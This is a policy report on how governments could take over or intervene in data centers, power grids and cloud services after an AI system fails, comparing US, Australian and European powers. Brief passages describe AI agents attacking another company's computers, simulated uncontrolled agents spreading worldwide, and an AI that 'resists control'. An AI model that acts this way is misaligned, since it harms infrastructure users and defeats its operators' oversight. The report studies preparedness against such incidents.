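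The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, even temporarily. The Supreme Court explained how to calculate the compensation in three cases from the 1940s and early 1950s.

In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government had taken part of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors leased to store car parts. The company had years left on its lease but had to clear the space for an occupation that might last only one year. The Supreme Court held that General Motors could receive the market price of such a short-term letting, which might be well above the rate for a long lease of empty space. A court could consider the cost of moving out when setting that price. The company could also recover for fixtures that the government destroyed or damaged, but not for lost profits or goodwill.

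In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court went further, holding by five votes to four that the government owed something for the lost value of the company's customer relationships as well as rent for its building and machines. The Army had taken over Kimball's laundry in Omaha in 1942 and run it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers, and many went elsewhere. General Motors could carry on its business from other premises, whereas the Army had effectively taken Kimball's whole business.

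In the third case, the government seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine in May 1943, along with most others in the country, to prevent a strike. The existing managers kept running it under federal direction. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Court held that this was still a taking and made the government pay $2,241.26 for losses due to a wage increase that federal officials had ordered. Four justices thought a government that takes over a business should generally bear its operating losses, but Justice Stanley Reed, whose vote decided the case, would have made the government pay only for losses that its own actions caused.

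Under Reed's approach, if a failing AI system was already losing the company $1 million a day when the government took over, the government could argue that it should not have to pay for losses from the fault it was trying to fix.

### Three months in a data center

Suppose the government takes a data center for three months, and similar space rents for $10 million a month on a short lease. The rent comes to $30 million.

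When the owner returns, it finds $5 million of damage to the cooling equipment. Engineers attribute $1 million of that to ordinary wear, which the rent already covers, so the government owes $4 million for damage.

The lost customers are harder to value. An appraiser thinks a buyer would have paid $60 million for the owner's customer contracts before the seizure and $45 million afterward. But the AI's faults had already led some customers to give notice, and the contracts would have lost $5 million in value even without the seizure, so the seizure caused $10 million of the $15 million drop.

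Whether the owner is compensated for customers who leave depends on whether it could have served them from another site. If it could, the case resembles General Motors, and the owner gets nothing for losing them, though it can ask the court to consider the $6 million it spent moving customers' data out and back when setting the rent. An owner with only one data center is in the same position as Kimball and can be compensated for the lost customers.

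| | Owner has other sites | Owner has no other site |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for three months | $30 million | $30 million |
| Moving costs reflected in the rent | Up to $6 million | None |
| Damage beyond ordinary wear | $4 million | $4 million |
| Lost customers | None | $10 million |
| Total | Up to $40 million | $44 million |

These figures assume that the government uses the building for its own purposes and pays its own running costs. If it left the business in the company's accounts, as it did with the coal mine, it might owe operating losses instead of rent. For example, if officials made the company hire 50 extra engineers at $20,000 a month each, their pay would come to $3 million over three months. Under Pewee Coal, the government would probably owe the company that sum if the extra pay pushed the business into a loss.

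The owner might wait years for the money. The Supreme Court decided Kimball's case seven years after the Army took its laundry, and Pewee's eight years after the government seized its mine. A small cloud company could fail while waiting that long, so a modern seizure law should provide for partial payment at the start.

### How quickly a court could block a seizure

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours of a company's request. Past cases took longer.

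| Seizure | First ruling against the government | When the seizure ended |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | None | After 13 days, when the government gave the property back |
| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | After 30 days | After almost ten months, despite that ruling |
| Steel mills, April 1952 | After 22 days | After 55 days, when the Supreme Court ruled |

In the steel case, a judge refused to step in on the first day. A different judge blocked the seizure on April 30, but the appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case within days and decided it on June 2.

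Judges are now used to ruling on presidential orders in days, so a company with a strong argument could expect a faster decision. They would still have to weigh the public interest, and few would order officials out of a data center overnight if dispatchers were using it to keep a city heated. In *Youngstown* the Court noted that owners might be unable to recover compensation if a seizure turned out to be unlawful. That favors early intervention by the courts, because it makes it harder for the government to argue that money can repair all the harm later.

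A very short seizure may end before a court finishes reviewing it. The judge in the first Montgomery Ward case was still considering it when the government returned the property, and he then dismissed the case. In an emergency that lasts a weekend, a company may have to rely on the wording of the seizure order for protection.

### What a seizure order should specify

Truman's steel order left managers in their jobs and kept the companies' existing rights and obligations in force. It required Sawyer to return each mill once possession was no longer necessary for national defense and he had reason to believe that "effective future operation" was assured. But it set no end date, and Jackson complained that nobody could tell when the government's possession would end.

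An order to take possession of a data center should name the buildings and systems it covers and expire after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless a senior official makes a new written finding. These limits would help the government defend the order in court, and the expiry date would force officials to consider whether they still needed the site.

Record-keeping should start before anyone changes a setting. Officials and the company could inspect the equipment together, save the system's logs and settings, and open a separate account for the government's costs. Without these records, neither side could show whether the AI or the government's engineers had overheated a processor. The company would need the same evidence to repair the AI.

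A data center also holds files that belong to thousands of customers. The order should let operators use only the data they need to keep services running, and require them to log every access. It should forbid investigators from treating government control of the servers as permission to search customers' files, which would ordinarily require a warrant. If officials copy the AI model to study the failure, the order should specify who keeps the copy and when they must delete it.

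The plan for returning the site has to work at short notice, since a judge could end the seizure while government engineers are still running the service. A 24-hour staffed handover, with the company changing every password at the end, would be safer than having the engineers all leave at once. The order should also require an equipment inspection on the last day so that the two sides can settle the bill for damage.

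Once the seizure order expires and the owner has the business back, the owner can normally switch the faulty AI on again. The government gave Montgomery Ward back to a chairman who had not changed his mind, and seized its properties again within eight months. Before leaving, officials would therefore need either a regulator's order forbidding a restart or the company's signed agreement to test the system before restarting it.

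## How other countries direct, enter or take over infrastructure

A US president who found a lawful way to seize a data center would gain the owner's rights over it but might still lack the passwords. Australia has a narrower power that could be more useful against a failing AI system. Its government can have specialists access a company's computers to change or delete the software, while the company keeps running the rest of its business. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany have recently overridden companies' owners instead, relying on existing staff to keep the machinery running.

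### Australia's three powers

For serious incidents, Part 3A of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* lets the home affairs minister authorize the department's top official, the secretary, to demand information from a company, direct it to act, or ask the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to step in. ASD is the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

| | Information direction | Action direction | Intervention request |
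|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | The company hands over information about the incident | The company must do something specific, or stop doing it | ASD works on the company's computers itself |
| What the minister must find | Directions would help the response | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | The same conditions, and an action direction would not be practical and effective |
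| Who must agree | The minister | The minister | The minister, the prime minister and the defence minister |
| Type of incident | Any serious incident | Any serious incident | A cyber security incident |
| Penalty for the company | Civil penalty | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Civil penalty for refusing ASD access or help |

Before using any of them, the minister must be satisfied that an incident has affected, is affecting or is likely to affect critical infrastructure. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security, unless the incident relates to a declared national emergency. The Act covers data storage and processing as well as energy, transport and communications, so the government would not need to argue that a data center's processors are a wire facility.

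The last-resort test is stricter, because the minister must find that no existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response. In the winter grid case, officials would have to consider the Australian Energy Market Operator first, because it can already order power plants to run. It did so in June 2022, when generators were holding back capacity under a price cap, and it suspended the wholesale market in the eastern and southern states for more than a week. The minister could turn to Part 3A if the plants were ignoring the market operator's instructions, or if the failing AI belonged to the market operator.

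The process can be quick. The company normally gets a draft of the authorization and 24 hours to comment, but the minister can skip this step if the delay would defeat the authorization's purpose. Ministers can agree by telephone and write up the decision within 48 hours. An authorization lasts up to 20 days. The minister can issue another when it expires, after considering how many there have already been.

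Australia's "unwilling or unable" test suits AI failures better than the surviving US seizure laws, most of which apply only after a company refuses or fails to fill an order. A cooperative Australian company that had lost control of its scheduler would qualify as unable. But an action direction must also be technically feasible, so the minister could not lawfully order the company to schedule plants by hand if it had no one who could. The minister could order the company to disconnect the scheduler, but would have to weigh the effect on the grid when deciding whether that was proportionate.

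A company that takes all reasonable steps to obey an action direction commits no offense, even if the AI prevents it from complying. The Act also protects the company from damages claims for acts done in good faith to comply. Contractors, such as a software firm that maintains the scheduler, have the same protection.

### What ASD may do inside a company's computers

An intervention request must specify what ASD will do, and the Act limits those actions to a list of acts involving computers. ASD may access and modify a computer, alter or delete its data and programs, change how it functions, and connect it to or disconnect it from a network. It may also remove computers from the building. It may not take offensive cyber action against whoever caused the incident.

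If an intruder tampered with an Australian grid company's AI scheduler and the company could not regain control, the government could take back control of the software without taking possession of the company. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) could cut the scheduler's connection to the plants, remove the intruder's changes and restore last month's version from a backup.

Replacing the scheduler with a different program would be harder to justify. The list mentions installing a program only where ASD needs it to analyze the system. ASD could argue that installing a replacement alters how the computer functions, or connect a separate computer already running the new scheduler. The Act's examples of responding to an incident include restoring an asset's functionality, which supports a broad reading. But ASD must disconnect any computer it adds once the request ends. The company would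 need its own replacement by then, or the minister would have to issue a new authorization.

ASD staff can require the company to let them into its premises, other than a home, and to give them information and assistance, which could include passwords and its engineers' help. If the company refuses entry, ASD staff can go in anyway, and police can use reasonable force against property. These powers don't allow force against a person, so officials could not carry an obstructive chairman out of the office, as soldiers did at Montgomery Ward. They would have to rely on the ordinary criminal law against obstructing public officials.

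ASD's staff and the police are immune from civil and criminal proceedings for what they do under the intervention powers. The Act provides for compensation where the government acquires property, but a company whose files ASD deleted by mistake might not qualify, because Australian courts distinguish between destroying property and acquiring it. ASD must report to ministers within three months on what it did and how well its actions worked. A parliamentary committee also receives a report, and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees ASD's actions.

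The powers do not extend to running the service. *Government Assistance*, a guide from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), says intervention "may only relate to computer-related activities." The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) could give dispatchers a working control system but could not provide the staff to operate it.

### When there is no attacker

Part 3A originally covered only cyber security incidents. After hackers stole customer data from the telephone company Optus and the insurer Medibank in 2022, Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, complained that the powers had been useless. They were designed to help stop an attack, but the government mostly needed to deal with the consequences for millions of customers.

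Parliament responded in 2024 with an amending act subtitled *Enhanced Response and Prevention*. Since December 20, 2024, the minister has been able to authorize information and action directions for any serious incident, including a flood or equipment failure. CISC's *Cyber Security Legislative Reforms* calls this an "all-hazards" approach. Intervention requests still require a cyber security incident.

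An AI scheduler's misreading of weather data could therefore be grounds for an action direction, but probably not for an ASD intervention. The Act defines a cyber security incident as *unauthorized* access to, or modification or impairment of, computers, programs, data or electronic communications. Access is unauthorized if the person who causes it isn't entitled to do so. A company's own scheduler that makes a bad decision is using access the company gave it, so no one has exceeded their authority.

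Early uncertainty about the cause could help the government, as with section 215A in the United States, because under the Act it does not matter whether anyone can identify the person responsible. If engineers then found an ordinary bug, the secretary would have to revoke the request once ASD's work was no longer needed to respond to a cyber incident.

The Act is harder to apply to an AI that resists its operator. One of the Act's examples of unauthorized access is an employee or agent who exceeds their authority, and a government lawyer might argue that this covers an AI agent. The argument is weak because the example describes a person and uses "agent" in its older legal sense of someone who acts for another.

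The minister would have a better argument against the company behind the AI, which is a legal person. When OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had no right to enter Hugging Face's computers. If agents broke into an Australian power company in the same way, the minister could argue that their developer had caused unauthorized access. A court would have to decide whether a company "causes" what its system does against its wishes. The argument would be much harder to make about a scheduler that the power company had installed itself.

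The government cannot use an action direction to make the company admit ASD, because the Act forbids directions that require a company to permit what an intervention request would cover. The company can still invite ASD in, as CISC notes that operators can always ask for help. If there is no attacker and the company neither fixes the AI nor accepts help, the minister could order the company to disconnect the scheduler and prosecute it if it refused, but could not send ASD to disconnect the scheduler.

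### Last resort, limited review

ASD appears never to have intervened under these powers. The Department of Home Affairs' *2024–25 Annual Report* states that the government used none of the Part 3A powers that year. This fits the government's promise to treat them as a last resort, but it also means nobody knows how well ASD would cope with a live control system it had not built.

The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* exempted Part 3A decisions from Australia's main judicial review statute, so companies have fewer ways to challenge them than they do decisions under most Australian laws. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes this exemption in its guide to the powers. A company could still ask the High Court to enforce the legal limits on the minister's authority, because the Constitution protects that route. It would be more likely to succeed by showing that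 the minister had ignored a statutory condition than by arguing that intervention was unwise.

The Act may also change soon. Slay (2026), in *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, found it too complex and said it did not explicitly address AI risks such as dependence on AI run from abroad. Many of the people and companies consulted wanted it to cover AI services and the largest cloud providers. Slay also pointed to companies that combine many small batteries and generators into a "virtual power plant", which have no obligations under the Act even if they control more in total than the 30 megawatts at which it applies to an ordinary generator. Software is likely to schedule such a plant, since a person could hardly manage thousands of home batteries individually. The minister might still be able to direct such a company in a crisis, because Part 3A directions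 can extend to other assets in the energy sector once a critical asset is affected.

In July 2026 the government began consulting on a second round of changes, according to Lander & Rogers' *SOCI Act 2026 reforms* (2026). Some concern a separate power in Part 3, which lets the minister direct a company when national security is at risk. At present the minister must first try to negotiate, obtain an adverse security assessment of the company and normally give 28 days' notice. The Department of Home Affairs' *SOCI directions powers reforms consultation and feedback summary* reports that businesses accepted the need for such a power but asked for clear thresholds and realistic time to comply.

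### British Steel: an unwilling owner

The British government wrote its steel powers to deal with an owner that was about to let its blast furnaces shut down. British Steel's plant in Scunthorpe had the country's last two working blast furnaces. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, said the plant was losing about £700,000 a day. In early 2025, talks over government support broke down, and ministers said Jingye had stopped buying enough raw material. If a blast furnace runs out of fuel and cools, the material inside can solidify, and restarting the furnace is then extremely expensive.

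The UK Parliament interrupted its Easter break to meet on Saturday, April 12, 2025, and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day. The Act applies where a steel company has stopped using certain equipment, or may stop, and a minister thinks continued use is in the public interest. The minister can direct the company to keep the equipment working. Officials can also enter the site, by force if necessary, and do what the company itself could do to keep the equipment in safe use. Disobeying a direction can lead to two years in prison.

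Officials went to the plant and arranged deliveries of coking coal and iron ore. Both furnaces stayed lit, and the company dropped plans that had put up to 2,700 jobs at risk. At the end of 2025, Jingye still owned the business, and the government was lending it hundreds of millions of pounds for wages and materials.

The workers already knew the job, as they had on the American railroads in 1917. They lacked raw materials and an owner willing to pay for them, and the government could supply money and legal authority. The Act's powers over equipment would probably cover control software at a steelworks, but they do not cover power companies or data centers.

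Britain also has a much broader emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make temporary regulations, including rules for requisitioning property, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as by disrupting energy supplies or electronic communications, even if there is no attacker. Ministers must show that the regulations are urgently needed and that existing laws may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used this power. The Act would give ministers a faster legal basis for taking over a grid company than passing a new law. Unlike the British proposals to shut down AI, it could also support an order to keep the service running.

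### Nexperia: control that stopped at the border

The Dutch government tried to control the chipmaker Nexperia's decisions while leaving its production alone. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On September 30, 2025, Economic Affairs Minister Vincent Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that apparently no minister had used before. The government cited serious failings in how the company was run and feared that chips and know-how important to Europe could become unavailable in an emergency.

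For up to a year, the order let the minister block or reverse certain company decisions, such as moving equipment, technology or staff. Ordinary production could continue. In a separate case brought by Nexperia's managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

China responded on October 4 by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70% of the company's chips went to China for the last stages of production, so the restriction soon threatened car factories around the world, and Honda stopped a plant in Mexico. Nexperia's Chinese unit told employees they could ignore instructions from the Dutch headquarters. The headquarters stopped sending the unit the silicon wafers it needed to make chips.

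China began allowing some exports again in November, and Karremans suspended the order on November 19. The court's measures against the chief executive stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

The order gave the minister influence over the headquarters but not over the factory that finished most of the chips. A government could have the same problem with a cloud company whose local data center depends on engineers and software in another country. If it took control of the local subsidiary, the parent company could cut off access to the software the same day. Before issuing such an order, officials should find out which parts of the service would still work without the foreign engineers and software.

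### Rosneft Deutschland: replacing the people in charge

Germany went further in September 2022, as it prepared to stop importing Russian oil. The government put two subsidiaries of the Russian state oil company Rosneft under the trusteeship of the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks. The subsidiaries accounted for about 12% of Germany's refining capacity. They owned shares in three German refineries, including a majority of the one at Schwedt, which supplies much of Berlin's fuel.

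The legal basis was section 17 of the Energy Security Act. It allows a trusteeship over a company that runs critical energy infrastructure if there is a concrete danger that the company will otherwise fail to do its job and put energy supplies at risk. The agency could replace managers and give them instructions. Rosneft, the Russian parent, lost the right to direct the companies but still owned them.

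The German government said that banks, insurers, suppliers and computer companies were becoming unwilling to deal with a Rosneft business. A trusteeship could reassure them without requiring anyone to learn a new control system. The existing staff kept the refineries running, and the Schwedt refinery replaced its Russian crude with oil from Kazakhstan and deliveries through the ports of Rostock and Gdańsk. In March 2023 the Federal Administrative Court rejected Rosneft's challenge. The trusteeship initially lasted six months, but the government kept renewing it, and the September 2025 extension ran until March 2026.

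Trusteeship would help most with a failing AI system if the company's management was blocking a repair or its software suppliers were about to leave. A trustee could sign new contracts, bring in engineers and approve a shutdown that the owner had resisted. The German test also covers whether the company can continue to do its job, so the government would not have to find an attacker or wait for the company to refuse an order.

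### India, China and France

Section 20 of India's Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the national or a state government take temporary possession of a telecommunications service or network in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. This power applies to companies authorized under the Act, so it fits a mobile network much better than an independent cloud company. The governments can also prioritize messages from chosen users, and suspend services on security or public-order grounds. Officials suspend services far more readily than they take possession of networks. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 84 internet shutdowns in India in 2024, under this Act and older laws. Critics object that the Act does not define "public emergency."

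China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 2010, covers a wider range of businesses. When a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security leads to mobilization, the state can requisition equipment and facilities from companies and individuals. It can also impose controls on whole industries, expressly including information networks, telecommunications, transport and energy. This wording would easily cover a cloud company or a grid's scheduling software. But because mobilization requires a threat to the nation, a software bug that caused a regional blackout would more naturally fall under China's separate emergency-response law. China appears never to have ordered a national mobilization under the mobilization law.

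Under France's defense code, which Parliament rewrote in 2023, the cabinet can requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to counter a current or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the nation's life. Prefects, who represent the national government in each region, have a separate power to requisition in urgent cases when public order or safety is at risk and their other powers are not enough.

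In October 2022, during a strike over pay, prefects used that power to order some workers back to fuel depots at ExxonMobil's Port-Jérôme refinery and TotalEnergies' site near Dunkirk. A court refused to suspend the Port-Jérôme orders, and the fuel began to move. In April 2023, a court suspended requisitions at another TotalEnergies refinery, in Normandy. Judges therefore examine whether officials have called up more people than they need.

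If a grid scheduler failed, a French prefect could in principle requisition recently retired dispatchers as well as those on duty, which an American official could not do with a rated order. But the retired dispatchers might not be competent to run a grid that had changed since they left.

### The powers compared

| Country and power | Trigger | Target | Can the state run the asset or enter its software? | Compensation | Court review | Actual use |
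|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: intervention request | Serious cyber incident that other measures cannot handle | Infrastructure in 11 sectors | It can change software but not run the whole service | Where the government acquires property | Excluded from the main review statute, but the High Court can enforce legal limits | None reported |
| UK: Steel Industry Act | Steelmaking equipment has stopped or may stop | Steel companies | Yes, at a steelworks | Ministers can create a scheme | Ordinary judicial review | British Steel, from April 2025 |
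| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act | Essential goods may be unavailable in an emergency | Companies that make or hold the goods | The Nexperia order covered company decisions only | None reported for Nexperia | Administrative courts | Nexperia, September to November 2025 |
| Germany: Energy Security Act | An energy company may fail to do its job | Critical energy companies | Yes, through the company's management | For expropriation, but trusteeship leaves ownership in place | Federal Administrative Court | Rosneft's subsidiaries, from September 2022 |
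| India: Telecommunications Act | Public emergency or public safety | Authorized telecom services and networks | Yes, by taking possession | Section 20 does not mention it | High courts and the Supreme Court | Frequent shutdowns, but no reported possession |
| China: Mobilization Law | National mobilization | Almost any business | Probably, through requisition and industry controls | For direct losses | Very limited for acts of national defense | No national mobilization reported |
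| France: requisition | Threat to essential activities, or a local emergency | People, companies, goods and services | Yes, using requisitioned staff | For direct, material losses | Administrative courts, sometimes within days | Fuel workers in 2010, 2022 and 2023 |

### What US law lacks

No US statute gives a cybersecurity agency a general power to enter a private company's computers and restore a service. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order other civilian federal agencies to secure their systems, but it mostly depends on consent when dealing with private companies. The nearest US practice is the use of search warrants, as in April 2021, when a federal court in Texas let the FBI remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft email servers without first asking the owners. But the FBI did not repair or run anything, and a warrant requires evidence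 of a crime, which an AI malfunction would not provide.

The United States also has no general equivalent of the German trusteeship for power or cloud companies, but it has a strong one for banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators closed it on a Friday, and by Monday customers could use their accounts at a government-run successor. The regulator offered employees one and a half times their pay to stay for 45 days. That system works because banks accept it as a condition of doing business and regulators rehearse it. Congress could write similar conditions for a company whose AI schedules a regional grid, to take effect if the company can't maintain a safe service.

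A law modeled on Australia's would need to allow intervention after a serious malfunction, not only after an attack, since engineers may not know the cause when they need help. It could still restrict officials to isolating software, restoring an earlier version or installing a replacement the company had already tested.

### Objections to the broader powers

Technology companies opposed the Australian intervention power when Parliament debated it in 2021. Microsoft argued that government specialists who did not know a company's systems could make an incident worse. The objection is especially strong for a power grid, where deleting the wrong program could cut off power plants along with the AI. The law partly addresses this by requiring the minister to consider how an intervention would affect the asset, and by letting ASD call on the company's engineers. Regular joint exercises would address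 it better, because ASD would have seen the control system before the emergency.

Opponents of the British steel law accepted that it was urgent but wanted it to have an expiry date. The government refused and promised regular updates to Parliament instead. Later ministers will therefore have a power that lawmakers examined for only a day. Australia limits each authorization to 20 days, which is easier to defend.

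French unions see requisition as a way to weaken the right to strike. After France requisitioned refinery workers in 2010, an International Labour Organization committee said unions and employers should help decide what minimum service an emergency requires. The same approach would make sense for dispatchers. Officials could agree in advance with the grid company and its staff on how many people a manual schedule needs, and requisition no more than that.

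Broad powers may also deter investment, particularly from foreign owners who fear that a government will use a technical failure as an excuse to take control. Defining clearly when the powers apply and paying owners promptly would reduce that fear, but would not prevent another government from retaliating. Nexperia's customers began running short of chips within weeks of the Dutch order.

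## Running the service after the order: staff, access and a worked case

The Dutch order over Nexperia could not make a factory in China finish the company's chips. An order to take a power grid or cloud service back from a failing AI system would also achieve little without skilled staff and the equipment and information they need. In Ukraine in 2015, utility workers had enough of all three to restore power by hand within hours of an attack. At Amazon in 2025, engineers who fully controlled their own systems still needed more than 14 hours to recover from a fault in their automation.

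### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut power to up to 225,000 customers, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report from E-ISAC, the US electricity industry's center for sharing threat information. The law firm Hunton notes that the attackers had started reconnaissance about six months earlier. They used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers and overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations.

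The companies switched to manual operation, sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. The automation took far longer to recover. More than two months later, the affected sites were still running "under constrained operations", according to the findings of a US investigation reported by NDTV. The companies could not repair the overwritten devices remotely and had to replace them, so recovery depended partly on spare parts.

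Closing a breaker is simpler than scheduling a region's power plants. A worker can see whether the breaker is open, and a crew can restore one substation with little information about the others. To schedule plants, dispatchers have to know what every plant can produce and how much power each line can carry. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence for keeping equipment that people can work by hand, but weaker evidence that people could replace an AI scheduler.

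### Fourteen hours at Amazon

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to ordinary automation at the company's northern Virginia data centers. The automation maintained the internet addresses that other programs use to find DynamoDB, a database service.

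In DynamoDB's automation, one program writes lists of addresses and several others install them. A delayed installer replaced a newer list with an old one. A second installer then deleted the old list because it was out of date. That left DynamoDB's main access point with no addresses, and the automation could not repair the mistake.

Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes. The fault had also disabled some of their internal tools, which they restored at 1:15 a.m. Some customers could not sign in to manage their own systems until 1:25. The engineers had restored all the addresses by 2:25, a little over two and a half hours after the failure.

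The rest of the recovery took almost 12 hours. During the database failure, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had gradually lost contact with them, and it became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to them all at once. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several fixes before they limited new work and restarted parts of the system. Later that morning, an automatic health check produced misleading results and began removing working equipment from service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. The outage ended at 2:20 p.m., although some customers' databases took until the next morning to recover.

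Emergency powers would have done little to shorten this outage. The engineers already had legal authority over the equipment and knew it better than any official could. They lacked a rehearsed recovery procedure and, for the first hour and a half, some of their tools. A government team taking over an unfamiliar cloud service would probably be slower than they were.

### What to check before an emergency

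Operators can test most of what they would need while the AI is still working. Regulators could ask to watch the tests, since a written plan may list people who have left or passwords that no longer work.

| What the operator needs | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| People who can run the service | Call the staff on the emergency roster without notice, and see whether they can fill three days of shifts | The same few people appear on every shift |
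| Passwords and physical access | Have staff open the control room and log in while the usual sign-in service is off | Only the AI supplier can change the settings |
| Trustworthy data | Compare readings on the screen with readings that staff take directly from the equipment | Every reading passes through the AI |
| Software that works without the AI | Run the older program on today's data and inspect the schedule it produces | Nobody has updated it since the AI arrived |
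| Spare parts | Match the parts in the storeroom to the equipment now in use | One foreign factory makes the part, with a wait of several months |
| A manual fallback | Run the service without the AI for a full shift, starting when demand is low | Staff have only discussed the procedure around a table |

Even with full access, staff may struggle to work out what is happening. Microsoft 365 was disrupted for roughly 24 hours on November 12 and 13, 2026, and Microsoft said neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused it (Castro, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden Windows defect that made servers stop responding under heavy load, after which the service automatically redistributed their traffic. Responders exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats as they struggled to keep track of theories and decisions (Reuters,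 *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show*, 2026). A grid operator could avoid some of that confusion by deciding in advance who keeps the single record of which plants the dispatchers control.

The outage also blocked chlorine warnings at a German theme park hotel, where 15 guests were injured, according to *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026). Alarms and dispatchers' instructions both need a second way to reach people.

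Backup equipment needs a realistic test too. In October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to a Google data center in London. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a misconfigured power controller contributed to the disruption, which affected Google's services for about six hours. An inspection might confirm that a backup generator exists but not show that the controller could fail to connect it.

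Older software is hard to keep ready. A program that has sat unused for a year may contain security flaws that attackers have since learned about, and hurried repairs can break it. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked outages at US banks and the National Security Agency in November 2026 to botched fixes for such flaws, many of which AI tools are now finding (Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*). Operators should therefore run the fallback program after every security update, so that they don't discover in an emergency that an update has disabled it.

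### What emergency planners recommend

RAND, an American research organization, has studied how governments might respond if they lost control of an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write procedures for escalating a problem, practice them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures.

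Later exercises showed why the thresholds matter. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a simulated crisis in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what was happening. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

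A grid operator may be able to avoid part of that debate by basing its threshold on loss of service. It could agree with regulators that dispatchers will take over if, say, 500 megawatts of demand goes unmet for ten minutes while plants have power to spare. The dispatchers could then act before anyone knew whether the AI was malfunctioning, under attack or resisting control.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the RAND exercises most relevant to reclaiming systems from AI, which took place in 2025. Participants advised the president during a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. They wanted to be able to shut down selected systems without shutting down everything, which implied a need for manual backups. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, and one group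 asked for communications that the AI could not compromise. They recognized that the government would need help from the companies that make and run the equipment, including companies abroad.

These requests are sensible, but the exercises are limited evidence for them. Each lasted two hours, and only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. Nobody tested whether a shutdown switch or a backup system would have worked. The scenario also involved agents spreading around the world, which is much harder to contain than a scheduler with a bug.

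In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) recommends measures that would also help with ordinary malfunctions. Infrastructure operators should keep alternative communications and be able to return to older or manual methods. Data centers should be able to isolate one customer's AI without disconnecting the others, though Jackson notes that it can be hard to tell which customer's system is causing the trouble.

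The main objection to all this is cost, and Jackson accepts that fallbacks can be expensive to maintain. If 12 dispatchers each practiced two days a month, at $800 per dispatcher per day, the practice would cost about $230,000 a year. Haranas cites an average cost of $1.85 million an hour for a serious business outage, so a year of practice would cost about as much as seven and a half minutes of such an outage. Older control equipment and spare parts would add to the cost, and the outage estimate is for businesses and may not apply to a grid. But practice looks cheap enough that a large operator would struggle to justify skipping it.

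Containment is itself disruptive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible", and argues that the second kind calls for investment in resilience beforehand. Practice may let an operator reduce an "extremely costly" incident to an ordinary one, because the operator can then disconnect the AI without cutting off its customers.

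### A shared AI service fails

Every number and time in this case is an assumption, including how quickly officials issue each order. The case also assumes that Congress extends the main powers of the Defense Production Act beyond December 11, 2026.

An American developer supplies the same AI model to a regional grid operator, a cloud provider and a cargo airline. At 6 p.m. on a freezing Monday, which is hour 0, the developer installs an update. The model starts misjudging which equipment and staff are available:

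- The grid operator's 40 plants, all the same size, could supply 23,000 megawatts, and customers need 20,000. The model holds the plants at 18,500, leaving a shortage of 1,500 megawatts.
- The cloud provider has 100,000 processors. The model sends work to overheated machines and loses one job in twenty.
- The airline normally makes 120 flights a day. The model assigns pilots who are in the wrong city or have already worked their legal maximum.

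No one has attacked the model, and it does not resist its operators. The developer will need more than three days to repair it. Officials choose these orders:

| | Grid operator | Cloud provider | Cargo airline |
|---|---|---|---|
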